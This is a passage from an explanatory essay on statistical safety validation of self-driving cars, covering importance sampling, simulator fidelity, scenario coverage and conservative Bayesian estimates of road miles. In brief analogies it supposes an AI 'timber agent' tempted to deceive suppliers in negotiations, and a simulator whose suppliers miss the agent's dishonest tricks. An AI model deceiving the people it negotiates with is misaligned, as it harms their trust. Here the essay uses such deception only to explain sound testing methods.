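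Each failure in situation x is given the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the situation's frequency on the road and q(x) is its frequency in the test. If a situation comes up 500 times as often in the test as on the road, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. The resulting estimate of the failure rate on the road is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, because multiplying q(x) by the weight leaves P(x). But the test must include every situation in which the car could fail, because weighting can't correct for a situation that never appears.

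The car in the earlier example fails in one in 100 sudden cut-ins and one in a million ordinary situations. Cut-ins make up one situation in 1,000, so the car fails about 11 times per million situations overall. A tester who sampled 100,000 situations as they occur on the road would expect about one failure, which is too few to estimate any of these rates.

Now suppose the tester runs 100,000 simulated situations and makes half of them cut-ins. The car fails in about 500 of the 50,000 cut-ins. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the 500 failures count as one. One in 100,000 is 10 per million, which is what cut-ins contribute to the true rate. Seeing 500 failed cut-ins at their natural frequency would have taken 50 million situations.

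The remaining 1 per million comes from ordinary traffic, where the method works less well. The car will probably not fail at all in 50,000 ordinary situations, but a single failure would have a weight of almost 2, as much as 1,000 failed cut-ins. About 19 in 20 repetitions of the test would give an estimate near 10 per million, and the other would give one near 30. The average is still 11, as expected in theory, but for the overall rate the test is only about five times as efficient as natural sampling, because the tester oversampled only the danger that was already known. To improve on that, the tester would have to find out which moments of ordinary traffic are also dangerous.

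### How much faster the experiments ran

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm to search for dangerous moments. The researchers put driving software on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, whose driving they modelled on public recordings of real traffic. The algorithm adjusted the other cars' positions, speeds and driving styles to produce more near-collisions, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for having made them more common. The algorithm learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster.

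Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling in the same simulator. The simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so the researchers estimated a total speedup over road testing of 10 to 300 times per processor. Much of that speedup came from fast computers. In one comparison, 1.3 million plain runs put the rate of near-collisions at about 12 per million. With only 100,000 runs, both methods gave an estimate of 20 per million, with a standard error of 9 for importance sampling and 14 for plain sampling. These near-collisions happened about once per 100,000 miles, which is some 900 times as often as deaths on American roads.

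In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported a much larger speed-up in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding traffic to be dangerous at the right moments. For most of a test, the other cars drive as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, the car that poses the greatest risk makes a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Standard reinforcement learning failed at the related task of generating crashes because nearly all the data came from moments that had no bearing on a crash. The researchers discarded those moments, over 99% of the total, and trained on the rest.

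They first tried this on 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway. The tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and about three times in 1,000 in the trained traffic, or 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two rates agreed. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million runs in natural traffic but an average of only 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. They also put a real car on two test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other gave the same precision as more than 20 million natural runs would have given on each. The paper bases its headline claim of a speed-up between 1,000 and 100,000 times on these results.

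*Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) called this compelling evidence for simulation. It is good evidence that the weighting works, but the "natural" traffic was also simulated, so the experiment compared two simulated crash rates and checked neither against the road. The benchmark for the two-lane highway rested on only about 37 crashes, so chance could shift it by a quarter. For the track tests, the researchers calculated the figure of 20 million natural runs without driving them. They varied the road layout and the other vehicles but left out conditions such as weather, and they counted any contact as a crash.

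Later researchers have built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies it to adaptive test environments, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method to support using learned traffic to expose failures.

The advantage is smaller on long trips. On a three-lane highway, Feng and colleagues needed about 18,000 kilometres of testing with 400-metre runs, but about 45,000 kilometres with 25-kilometre trips. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step, so the weights become more uneven the more often the tester intervenes. Feng and colleagues limited this unevenness by intervening rarely.

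For an agent with a memory, six months of work is a single run. Suppose the timber agent gets a tempting chance to deceive in one of every 20 real negotiations, or about five times in a run of 100. To save time, a laboratory raises the rate to one in five, so that a typical run contains 20 temptations. A run with the natural five would then have a weight of about 12,000 but would occur only once in some 67,000 runs, while a run with 20 would have a weight below one in a million. The weighting is still valid in principle, but the estimate would depend on a kind of run that would probably never occur in the laboratory. Adding only a few temptations to each run would avoid this problem but save much less time.

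### Where the true frequencies come from

The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of P(x), the real frequency of each situation. O'Kelly and colleagues accepted that their failure rate is meaningful only if researchers can estimate how ordinary traffic behaves. They pointed out that the search still finds dangerous situations when P(x) is wrong, so it remains mostly useful for finding faults even when the failure rate is unreliable.

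Small errors can also grow during a run. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a driverless car following a human driver. If the simulated driver's behaviour varies slightly less than a real driver's, the gap between the cars is nearly right after one step, but the error builds up over many steps and the simulation can seriously underestimate the crash rate. If a model understates the probability of each of ten moves by 5%, it understates the probability of the whole sequence by 40%.

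Yan and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting their driver models until the long-run pattern of simulated traffic matched that of recorded traffic. The recordings covered about 8,200 hours of driving at roughly 45 to 90 miles per hour, on dry roads in daylight. A crash rate based on them would apply to those conditions, and a developer who wanted one for city streets on a wet night would have to collect new data.

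So developers who use importance sampling still need road miles, but they need them to measure how often dangerous situations occur. By the formula in the previous section, measuring any frequency to within 20% takes about 96 observations. If a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles, a fleet can measure its frequency in about 10 million miles, far fewer than the 8.8 billion needed to measure the death rate. For something that happens once in 10 million miles, the fleet needs almost a billion. The developers' case is strongest for dangers that are too rare to test efficiently on the road but common enough for a fleet to measure their frequency.

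### What Waymo says simulation cannot replace

Waymo has never claimed that simulation can replace all road driving. In April 2020, while its cars were off the road because of the pandemic, it said that most learning and development happened in simulation, but it called real-world driving an essential part of validation. In December 2025, it said that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test operator could reproduce what its cars encounter when driving fully autonomously.

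The last of the ten lessons Waymo published in August 2026 is that there is "no substitute" for fully autonomous miles. The company argues that a developer can run billions of miles in simulation or under human supervision, but the system only matures when it has sole responsibility for the driving. Driving without supervision, it says, reveals new situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". Importance sampling cannot correct for this, because reweighting the results cannot account for situations the test never includes. An operator who takes over early can also hide these situations, which is why Waymo separates rider-only miles from other road miles.

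Waymo has a commercial reason to say this. Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president who wrote the article, wanted to counter the idea that better AI offers a shortcut to safe driverless cars, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A standard based on driverless miles favours Waymo, which has the most of them, and would be hard for newer rivals to meet. But Waymo also has one of the most elaborate simulators in the industry and would save a lot of money if simulated miles were enough. It relies on simulated miles for most of the learning and much of the testing before a release, yet it still treats driverless miles as something a simulator can't supply.

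## The case that a simulated mile is not a road mile

Waymo's doubts about simulation come from its experience running a fleet. Other critics base their objections on the logic of testing, and most of these apply to any developer's simulator, however realistic it looks.

### Checking the simulator

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, made an early version of this case. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a much stricter target than Kalra and Paddock. They put the human death rate at about one per million hours of driving, and assumed that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer. A billion hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, and by the rule of three a tester would need about 90 billion miles without a death for 95% confidence. Any change to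 the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

Some developers proposed to drive tens of billions of miles in a simulator instead of on the road. Suppose their engineers have tested one version of the driving software in both settings and found that the chance of a crash per hour differs by less than one in a billion. They then switch to a new version, which once in 100 million hours does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old version never did this, so the earlier checks did not test how people respond to it, and the simulated drivers may well carry on as if nothing had happened. The simulator would then understate the new version's crash rate by ten times that margin, even though it was accurate for the old version.

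Testers would have to drive π′ on the road for about 300 million hours, or 9 billion miles, to have a 95% chance of seeing its odd action even once. The simulator was supposed to replace road testing on that scale. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself.

The argument proves that a successful check can fail to carry over to new software, but not that it usually does. If π′ only brakes slightly earlier than π, people have probably already reacted to similar braking in the recorded data. The risk grows as the new behaviour departs further from the old. An agent with a memory can depart from its first-day behaviour even if nobody replaces its software. A laboratory might know that its simulated suppliers react realistically to an honest timber agent but have no evidence that they would react realistically to an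 evasive one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It sets safe distances by assuming the worst that other road users might reasonably do, so that a car that follows its rules never causes a crash. Developers then don't have to predict human behaviour, and they can measure sensing errors on recorded data. The researchers claimed that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target.

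Redundancy reduces the testing needed. If two sensing systems fail independently, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours and both will fail together only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers could establish the 32,000-hour rate with about 95,000 failure-free hours. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that it is risky to assume separately written programs fail independently. Cameras and radar are more likely to do so because they work on different physical principles, but they can still share a fault in a map or in the software that combines their data. The guarantee also covers only crashes that the car causes, and regulators would have to agree on what counts as reasonable behaviour by other road users.

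Mobileye still aims for zero crashes caused by its driving policy. According to its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company trains that policy on billions of simulated driving hours, which it can generate overnight, while formal safety rules govern the critical decisions. Mobileye relies on those rules, rather than the simulated hours, for its safety claim.

World models have made simulators harder to check. In a traditional simulator, engineers write the physics and can compare it with measurements. A world model learns from recordings of human drivers, so it has to extrapolate whenever the tested car does something those drivers didn't. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap.

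Oefinger and colleagues tested two publicly available driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips, each with a commanded manoeuvre. Vista's video was closer to real footage than Epona's on the standard measure of visual quality. But Vista's simulated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for random guessing. Vista's average error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. Results from two research models are little evidence of the quality of Waymo's model, but they are a good reason not to judge a simulator by how realistic its video looks. Oefinger and colleagues would accept a world model's results as safety evidence only after developers had shown, within stated conditions, that good results in the model correlate with good results on the road.

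Waabi tries to show that its software drives much the same way in simulation as on the road. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), the company's founder, explains that Waabi rebuilds a real drive in its simulator with the same road users, weather and light. The same software release then drives the simulated version, and engineers compare the two paths. Waabi's 99.7% realism score is calculated as (1 − average relative distance) × 100. Urtasun argues that matching overall statistics isn't enough, because a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons.

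This is a much better test than visual quality, and Waabi can repeat it for every release. But each run lasts only tens of seconds and recreates a real drive, so an action that occurs once in 100 million hours will almost certainly not appear. An average can also hide rare failures. If 999 runs out of 1,000 scored 99.8% and the last scored zero, the average would still be 99.7%.

Paired runs can also make road data go further. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a statistical method called control variates, which in its basic form estimates the road average as

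R + β(S₂ − S₁).

R is the average result over a set of road scenes, S₁ is the simulator's average over the same scenes, and S₂ is its average over many more scenes. β reflects how closely the road results follow the simulated ones. If the simulator always puts cars 20 centimetres too close together, the error appears in both S₁ and S₂ and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In a test at intersections, 138 paired road scenes and 781 extra simulated scenes gave the same precision as 807 road scenes alone.

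That cuts the road data needed nearly sixfold, and it deals with a constant bias directly. But the test measured the closest distance to another vehicle, which can be measured in every scene. If it had measured crashes, the 138 road scenes would almost certainly have contained none, and nobody could have calculated how closely real crashes correlate with simulated ones.

### Hazards nobody thought to simulate

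Even if a simulator reproduced every situation perfectly, engineers would still have to decide which situations to run. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, accept that simulation can spare developers from waiting for a known rare event to happen again on the road. But simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to discover such events. Repairing the software until it passes every test doesn't solve this, because the remaining faults are the ones the tests can't find, a problem software testers call the pesticide paradox.

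The problem is more serious when there are many kinds of hazard. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. If there are only 100 kinds of hazard, all equally common, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will meet each about 100 times, and engineers can add them all to the simulator. If there are a million equally common kinds, the fleet will meet about 10,000 hazards, nearly all of them different, and 99% of the kinds will remain unseen. Fixing every problem the fleet found would lower the rate by only about 1%.

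Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, thinks real roads are more like the second case. He is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. Many of the hazards he describes are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, at a stop sign on a fixed pole, a car should stop, let any pedestrian cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car can be trained on plenty of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning the difference.

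Waymo's best answer to Koopman is to convert dashcam footage into simulations, because human drivers cover far more miles than any test fleet and record things no engineer would have thought of. Koopman, Kane and Black themselves expected cars without automated systems to collect much of the data. But a dashcam recording shows how people reacted to a human driver, who may have driven quite differently from how the software would. Koopman expects generative AI to help with unusual combinations but not to solve the problem fully, though he presents this as a bet.

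Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, also object to using synthetic data for both development and testing. Koopman told Axios in February 2026 that "you have AI talking to AI" and asked where the ground truth was. Cummings called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and predicted that this would lead to deaths.

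Suppose a world model has learned from very few floods and treats deep water as a harmless wet road. Software trained in this simulation learns to drive straight through the water, then passes a test in the same simulation. Another billion simulated miles would only repeat the mistake. Something similar could happen in a laboratory if the same language model played both the timber agent and its suppliers, since the suppliers might miss the same dishonest tricks that the agent's own checks miss.

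The objection is convincing when the training and the test share their errors, but it doesn't apply to all synthetic data. Paired runs like Waabi's add evidence from outside the simulator, and Urtasun told Axios that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it. Waymo pointed to its low crash rate over 127 million rider-only miles, which is good evidence about its cars but doesn't show how reliable the simulator's results are.

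Robotaxi companies also rely on remote assistants, people the car can contact when its software can't determine what to do. The car then doesn't need to have met every hazard, but it does need to detect when it can't handle one. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. To test whether the car asks for help, a developer therefore needs situations that are new to it, and a library built from known hazards may not contain many.

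### When testers can stop

Even with a good simulator and a large scenario library, a developer has to decide when it has tested enough, and Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing has no satisfactory rule for this. Suppose a scenario in which another car cuts in has ten variables, such as the speeds, the gap and the rainfall. Testing ten values of each gives 10 billion combinations, while testing five gives fewer than 10 million. Testers using the coarser grid would reach "full coverage" about a thousand times sooner without making the car any safer.

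Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the remaining risk by the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). This is the θ introduced earlier, the chance of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile.

A developer can then set an acceptable pfs and test until the evidence supports it. By the rule of three, 300,000 randomly drawn scenarios without a failure support a pfs below one in 100,000. The same number of successes on hand-picked scenarios doesn't support any particular pfs unless the testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs.

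Counting repaired faults is no substitute, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Repairing a hundred of the "5,000-year bugs" that Zhao and colleagues cite from IBM's software prevents one failure every 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

Whether ordinary miles or scenario-based tests find a fault sooner depends on how common its kind of scenario is. Zhao and colleagues also worked out the dividing line for a fault that occurs in only one of n kinds of scenario, assuming that testers divide their tests evenly among the kinds and that tests within each kind are as varied as real driving. Scenario-based testing is better than mile-based testing if the faulty kind makes up less than 1/n of real driving, and worse if it makes up more. With 100 kinds, the dividing line is 1%. Scenario-based testing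 gives the faulty kind ten times as many tests as ordinary miles would if that kind makes up 0.1% of driving, but only a tenth as many if it makes up 10%. A developer looking for an unknown fault can't tell in advance which side of the line it is on.

One reply is to measure the missing frequencies. Besides importance sampling, testers can use a method by de Gelder and colleagues. Testers list the kinds of scenario in the design domain, measure how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulate the car's response, and add up the expected failures. But de Gelder and colleagues concluded that identifying all the relevant kinds needed more research. The frequencies also change with new roads and roadworks, so a developer has to keep measuring them.

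The simulator's accuracy is a separate source of doubt, and Zhao and colleagues proposed a formal measure for it, Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let θ̂ʳ be the pfs estimated from road tests and θ̂ˢ the pfs estimated from simulated ones. The simulator meets the standard if

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and α is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. In their invented example, which counts near misses as failures, 500 road scenarios produce 17, a rate of 3.4%, while 2,000 simulated scenarios produce 45, or 2.25%. The testers want the two rates to agree to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Given the chance variation in both samples, the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails.

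The testers then double the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and find 102 near misses. This raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and barely passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

That range is precise only about the simulated world. The testers have shown only that the simulator agrees with the road to within 2 percentage points, and the original 500 road scenarios already give the road rate to within about 1.6 points. In this example, the extra simulated tests provide much more information about the simulator than about the road. A stricter tolerance would make them more useful, but the testers would need more road data to show that the simulator met it.

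The measure works even less well for rare events. If a car crashes in one scenario in a million, 500 road tests will almost certainly produce no crashes, and a simulator in which crashes were impossible would match those results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample can lead testers to certify an inaccurate simulator. They suggest adding evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and how it was developed, but leave the method for combining all the evidence to future work. Their definition also treats crashes the simulator misses the same as crashes that happen only in simulation, although the missed crashes are the main danger.

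### What could replace field testing

Better use of statistics might reduce the amount of road driving needed, even if no simulator can replace it on its own. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten possible ways to do this, mainly with automatic emergency braking in mind. They asked whether testers can calculate the saving (quantifiability), whether the method could make the conclusion wrong (threats to validity), whether the necessary data and procedures exist (missing links), and whether a tester could use the method without seeing inside the system (black-box compatibility). The table gives their ratings for five of the ten, and "good" is favourable on every criterion.

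| Approach | Quantifiability | Validity | Readiness for use | Black-box compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting less statistical confidence | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Checking the results continuously during the test | Good | Medium | Good | Good |
| Estimating crash rates from close calls | Good | Poor to good | Medium | Poor to good |
| Replaying recorded drives in simulation | Good | Medium | Poor | Poor |
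| Scenario-based testing | Medium to good | Medium | Medium | Poor to good |

Replaying old recordings can save a developer from driving the whole distance again after a software change, provided the replay is valid. But if a new car has different sensors, or the same ones in a different place, its recordings would look different, so the old ones would have to be converted. Betschinske and colleagues found no published way to show that converted recordings are good enough. They found only a 2021 press release in which a company claimed to have a solution but gave few details.

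Scenario-based testing offers no direct way to convert a number of scenarios into an equivalent number of miles, and Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage. Researchers have also shown that results don't always change smoothly, so a car that passes at two neighbouring speeds may fail at one between them, although testers tend to assume it will pass. Even if developers solved these problems, they would probably still depend on some road driving, because they need road data to check whether the scenario library is complete.

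Close calls are a promising alternative because they are much more common than crashes. Some researchers fitted a statistical model to the most dangerous moments of ordinary driving and estimated crash rates consistent with traffic statistics, using far fewer miles than a direct test needs. But the results depended heavily on how they measured danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had also warned that the relation between close calls and crashes probably does not hold in the rare, difficult cases.

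Betschinske and colleagues concluded that none of the ten approaches can fully replace field testing. They describe their ratings as subjective, and the car-parts company Continental funded the work and employed two of the co-authors. Developers may also have methods they haven't published. The conclusion still leaves plenty of room for simulation, since testers could combine several approaches and each might save some driving.

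Developers can't rely on field testing alone for highly automated cars either, because the standard calculation would require impossible distances. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, instead suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over as for current systems that a driver must supervise constantly. This is far less than the calculation would require, so developers who follow the draft need other evidence to make up the difference.

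## The case for counting simulation as prior evidence

A developer that can't drive enough miles to show that its car is safe, and can't rely on its simulator alone, can combine the two kinds of evidence. On this view, simulation and other checks justify some confidence in the car before it goes on the road, and road miles have to supply the rest. The hard part is choosing how much confidence to start with, because starting too high can make almost any car look safe.

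### Starting from limited beliefs

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor begins with a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one. They might have good reasons to be 80% confident that the rate is below some figure, but no idea how to spread the other 20% over the worse rates. Statisticians often choose a convenient curve instead. If the car then drives without failing, the data contain too little information to correct a badly chosen curve, so its shape can determine the result.

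Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of a full prior distribution. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give.

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues used the method to recalculate RAND's figure of 275 million death-free miles. Their assessor starts with ε, the developer's goal for the death rate. In the main example ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also states θ, the probability, before road testing, that the car has met the goal. The assessor makes no assumption about how badly the car has missed the goal if it has.

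The claim to be tested is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose death rate is p. The most pessimistic prior for this claim has only two points. It gives probability θ to a car that only just meets the goal, and 1 − θ to a car that is only just more dangerous than human drivers. Of all unsafe cars, this second one is the hardest to tell from a safe one. A far more dangerous car would probably kill someone during the test, so a record without deaths would soon rule it out.

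After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With θ = 0.9 and 69 million miles driven without a death, the fraction is about 95%. A car at the goal has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The numerator is therefore 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, and the denominator is 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.47, or about 0.94.

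An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal therefore needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. Waymo's present fleet drives 69 million miles in about four months. An assessor with 10% confidence needs 476 million. At θ = 0.5 the formula gives 273 million, so RAND's requirement is about what a cautious assessor would ask of a car with even odds of being 100 times safer than a human driver. At θ = 0.95 the assessor needs no road miles, because they start with the required confidence.

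Here, unlike in RAND's test, 95% confidence means the car is at least 95% likely to meet the limit, if the stated beliefs are justified.

The method also never lets the assessor claim a rate below ε, however far the car drives without a death, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect one. But it needs little testing to support undemanding claims. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) suggests vehicles that inspect offshore rigs as a possible case. If the claim is fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles and the goal is one per 10,000, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, while the RAND method needs about 3,000.

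### How much confidence simulation can supply

Zhao and colleagues expect θ to come partly from simulation and hold that failure-free simulated driving would strengthen it. But their 90% example rests mainly on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These don't need machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The assessor would set an initial θ by asking what fraction of similar systems that had undergone similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

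It would be hard to justify a θ of 90% with simulation alone. By the failure-free formula, 90% confidence in a rate of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles requires about 21 billion simulated miles without a death. RAND's kind of confidence isn't the same as θ, so this is only a rough guide. At Waymo's 2020 pace, simulating that distance with a single software version would take almost three years. The simulated traffic would also have to match real traffic, and the simulator would have to be accurate to about one death in 10 billion miles.

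A developer can choose an easier goal and need only slightly more road driving. If ε is a tenth of the human rate instead of a hundredth, the road requirement at θ = 0.9 rises from 69 million miles to 76 million. The simulated distance required falls to 2.1 billion miles, which the simulator could cover in three and a half months. The saving of almost 200 million road miles then depends on whether anyone can show that the simulator is accurate to about one death in a billion miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument about untested software is a good reason to doubt that anyone can.

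Doubt about the simulator also limits θ, however many simulated miles the car drives. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its simulator is accurate enough and has no other evidence about the car. If the simulator is wrong, its results may not be evidence of how the car will perform on the road, so a cautious assessor would not set θ above 0.8. With the original goal, the car would then need about 144 million death-free road miles. That is about half of RAND's figure, so on this view even an imperfect simulator can save a lot of road testing. Better evidence of the simulator's accuracy would reduce the 144 million, but another billion simulated miles wouldn't.

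### After a failure

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. By the same formula, an assessor with θ = 0.9 would need about 1.6 billion miles with one death to be 95% confident that the car matches human drivers, compared with 435 million under RAND's method. Waymo's fleet would take nearly eight years to drive 1.6 billion miles at its present pace.

The requirement rises so much because the worst prior changes once a death has occurred. Zhao and colleagues allow the car's death rate to be as low as one per 10^15 miles, a floor set by events such as a tyre failing on a highway. A pessimist can therefore suppose that a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, which makes one death strong evidence that the car missed the goal. Strong prior beliefs therefore help a developer most before any deaths occur. With 43 deaths, showing a 20% improvement on human drivers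 takes 79 billion miles by this method, but about 5 billion by RAND's.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor, a program that either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. (By "fidelity" they mean the amount of detail in such records, not the realism of a simulator.)

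The type of failure makes no difference to the assessment until a failure occurs, but then it can make an enormous difference. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. One who takes the type into account, and can put a lower limit on how rare each type could be, would need about 10 trillion.

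Without such a limit, no number of correct decisions could make up for a single miss, because a pessimist could suppose that a good monitor never misses a danger. A calculation can be conservative about the evidence it uses and still be too optimistic if that evidence leaves something out. The missing detail can be hard to recover. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers may have to simulate the drive without the braking to find out whether it was needed.

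Salako and Muhammad also tested the constant-rate assumption. If the assessor has any doubt that failures are independent, confidence rises at first with failure-free operation but eventually falls, because a long run without failures might only mean that the monitor has spent all its time in easy conditions.

### Moving from one setting to another

Zhao and colleagues built a second model for when developers change their software or expand to new cities, as they keep doing. The car has driven a certain distance without a death in setting A, such as a city or a software version, and the developer wants to know how many miles it must drive without a death in setting B. The assessor has confidence θ that the car meets its goal in A, and confidence φ that its death rate in B is no higher than in A.

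The worst prior now contains three possibilities. In this table, a and b are the miles driven in A and B.

| Possibility | Probability before testing | With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.8 | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car just meets the goal in both settings | θ + φ − 1 | 70% | (1 − ε)^(a+b) |
| The car is just worse than human drivers in both | 1 − θ | 10% | (1 − p)^(a+b) |
| The car is almost perfect in A but just worse than human drivers in B | 1 − φ | 20% | about (1 − p)^b |

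The assessor multiplies the probability of each case by the chance of no deaths in that case, then adds the products. The confidence that the car matches human drivers in B is the share of this total that comes from the case where the car meets the goal in both settings.

Suppose the car has already driven 69 million clean miles in A. If φ is 1, those miles count in full as miles in B, and the car needs no further testing. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million clean miles in B. If φ is 0.8, Zhao and colleagues report that it needs around 170 million, but their formula gives 177 million.

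Even with 80% confidence that the result in B will be equal or better, the developer needs more miles in B than it needed in A. This is because the assessor had direct reasons to believe that the car met its goal in A, but the only reason to believe the same of B is the comparison, which clean miles in A don't test. An assessor with independent evidence about B could start afresh with that instead, though Zhao and colleagues warn that discarding relevant knowledge may be unwise.

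Driving further in A helps at first, because it makes it less likely that the car is unsafe in both settings. With φ at 0.8, the requirement for B falls to about 161 million miles when the car has driven roughly 350 million in A, then starts to rise. A car that just meets the goal would cause a death about once in 9 billion miles. If the car drives 100 billion miles in A without causing one, it is more likely to be almost perfect in A than to just meet the goal. In the worst prior, a car that is almost perfect in A is unsafe in B, so the requirement for B would by then be almost 1.2 billion miles.

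A worst-case prior is the most pessimistic one that the assessor's beliefs allow, so the assessor need not believe that these three possibilities are the only ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that such a prior does not represent the assessor's actual beliefs. An assessor who could rule out near-perfection in A, or had separate evidence about B, would get a less pessimistic result.

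A more recent version of the model, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), includes some of that separate evidence. Its example is a car that has driven through the winter and will continue in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving but only 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also has some prior confidence in the car's summer performance. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levelled off as the winter record grew. The paper presents this method as an alternative to the usual practice, in which developers either count all their old evidence or discard it.

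### Treating the simulator as setting A

Zhao and colleagues designed the two-setting model for cities and software versions. They did not propose or test using it with a simulator as A and the road as B. But this use expresses the disagreement about simulated miles as a single number, φ, the probability that the car is no more dangerous on the road than in the simulator.

Setting φ to 1 gives the strongest version of the developers' case, in which a clean simulated mile counts as much as a clean road mile. At φ = 0.99, simulation could still replace road testing entirely, since by the formula any clean simulated distance between about 93 million and 14 billion miles would be enough. At φ = 0.8, the car would need at least 161 million road miles no matter how long the simulator ran. If the assessor gave only even odds that the road was as safe as the simulator, 69 million clean simulated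 miles would leave about 300 million to drive on the road, which is more than RAND's figure.

A little doubt about the simulator therefore matters far more than many simulated miles. Justifying φ = 0.99 would take very good evidence. Engineers could raise φ by making the simulator deliberately harsher than the road, with, for example, more careless drivers and worse visibility, so that a car that copes in simulation should cope at least as well on the road. This works for known hazards, but Koopman's objection still applies, because a hazard that the simulator leaves out would make the road more dangerous than the simulation.

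The rising requirement also makes more sense for a simulator than for a city. Even a car 100 times safer than a human driver should have about 11 deaths in 100 billion miles. If a car drives that far in simulation without a death, there is reason to suspect that the simulator can't produce the crashes that happen on roads, and to examine it.

The calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that one software version drove all the miles and that simulated traffic has the same mix of situations as real traffic, but developers' published totals meet neither condition. It also assumes that simulated deaths occur at a steady rate, while most simulated tests measure collisions and close calls.

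### Putting cars on the road in stages

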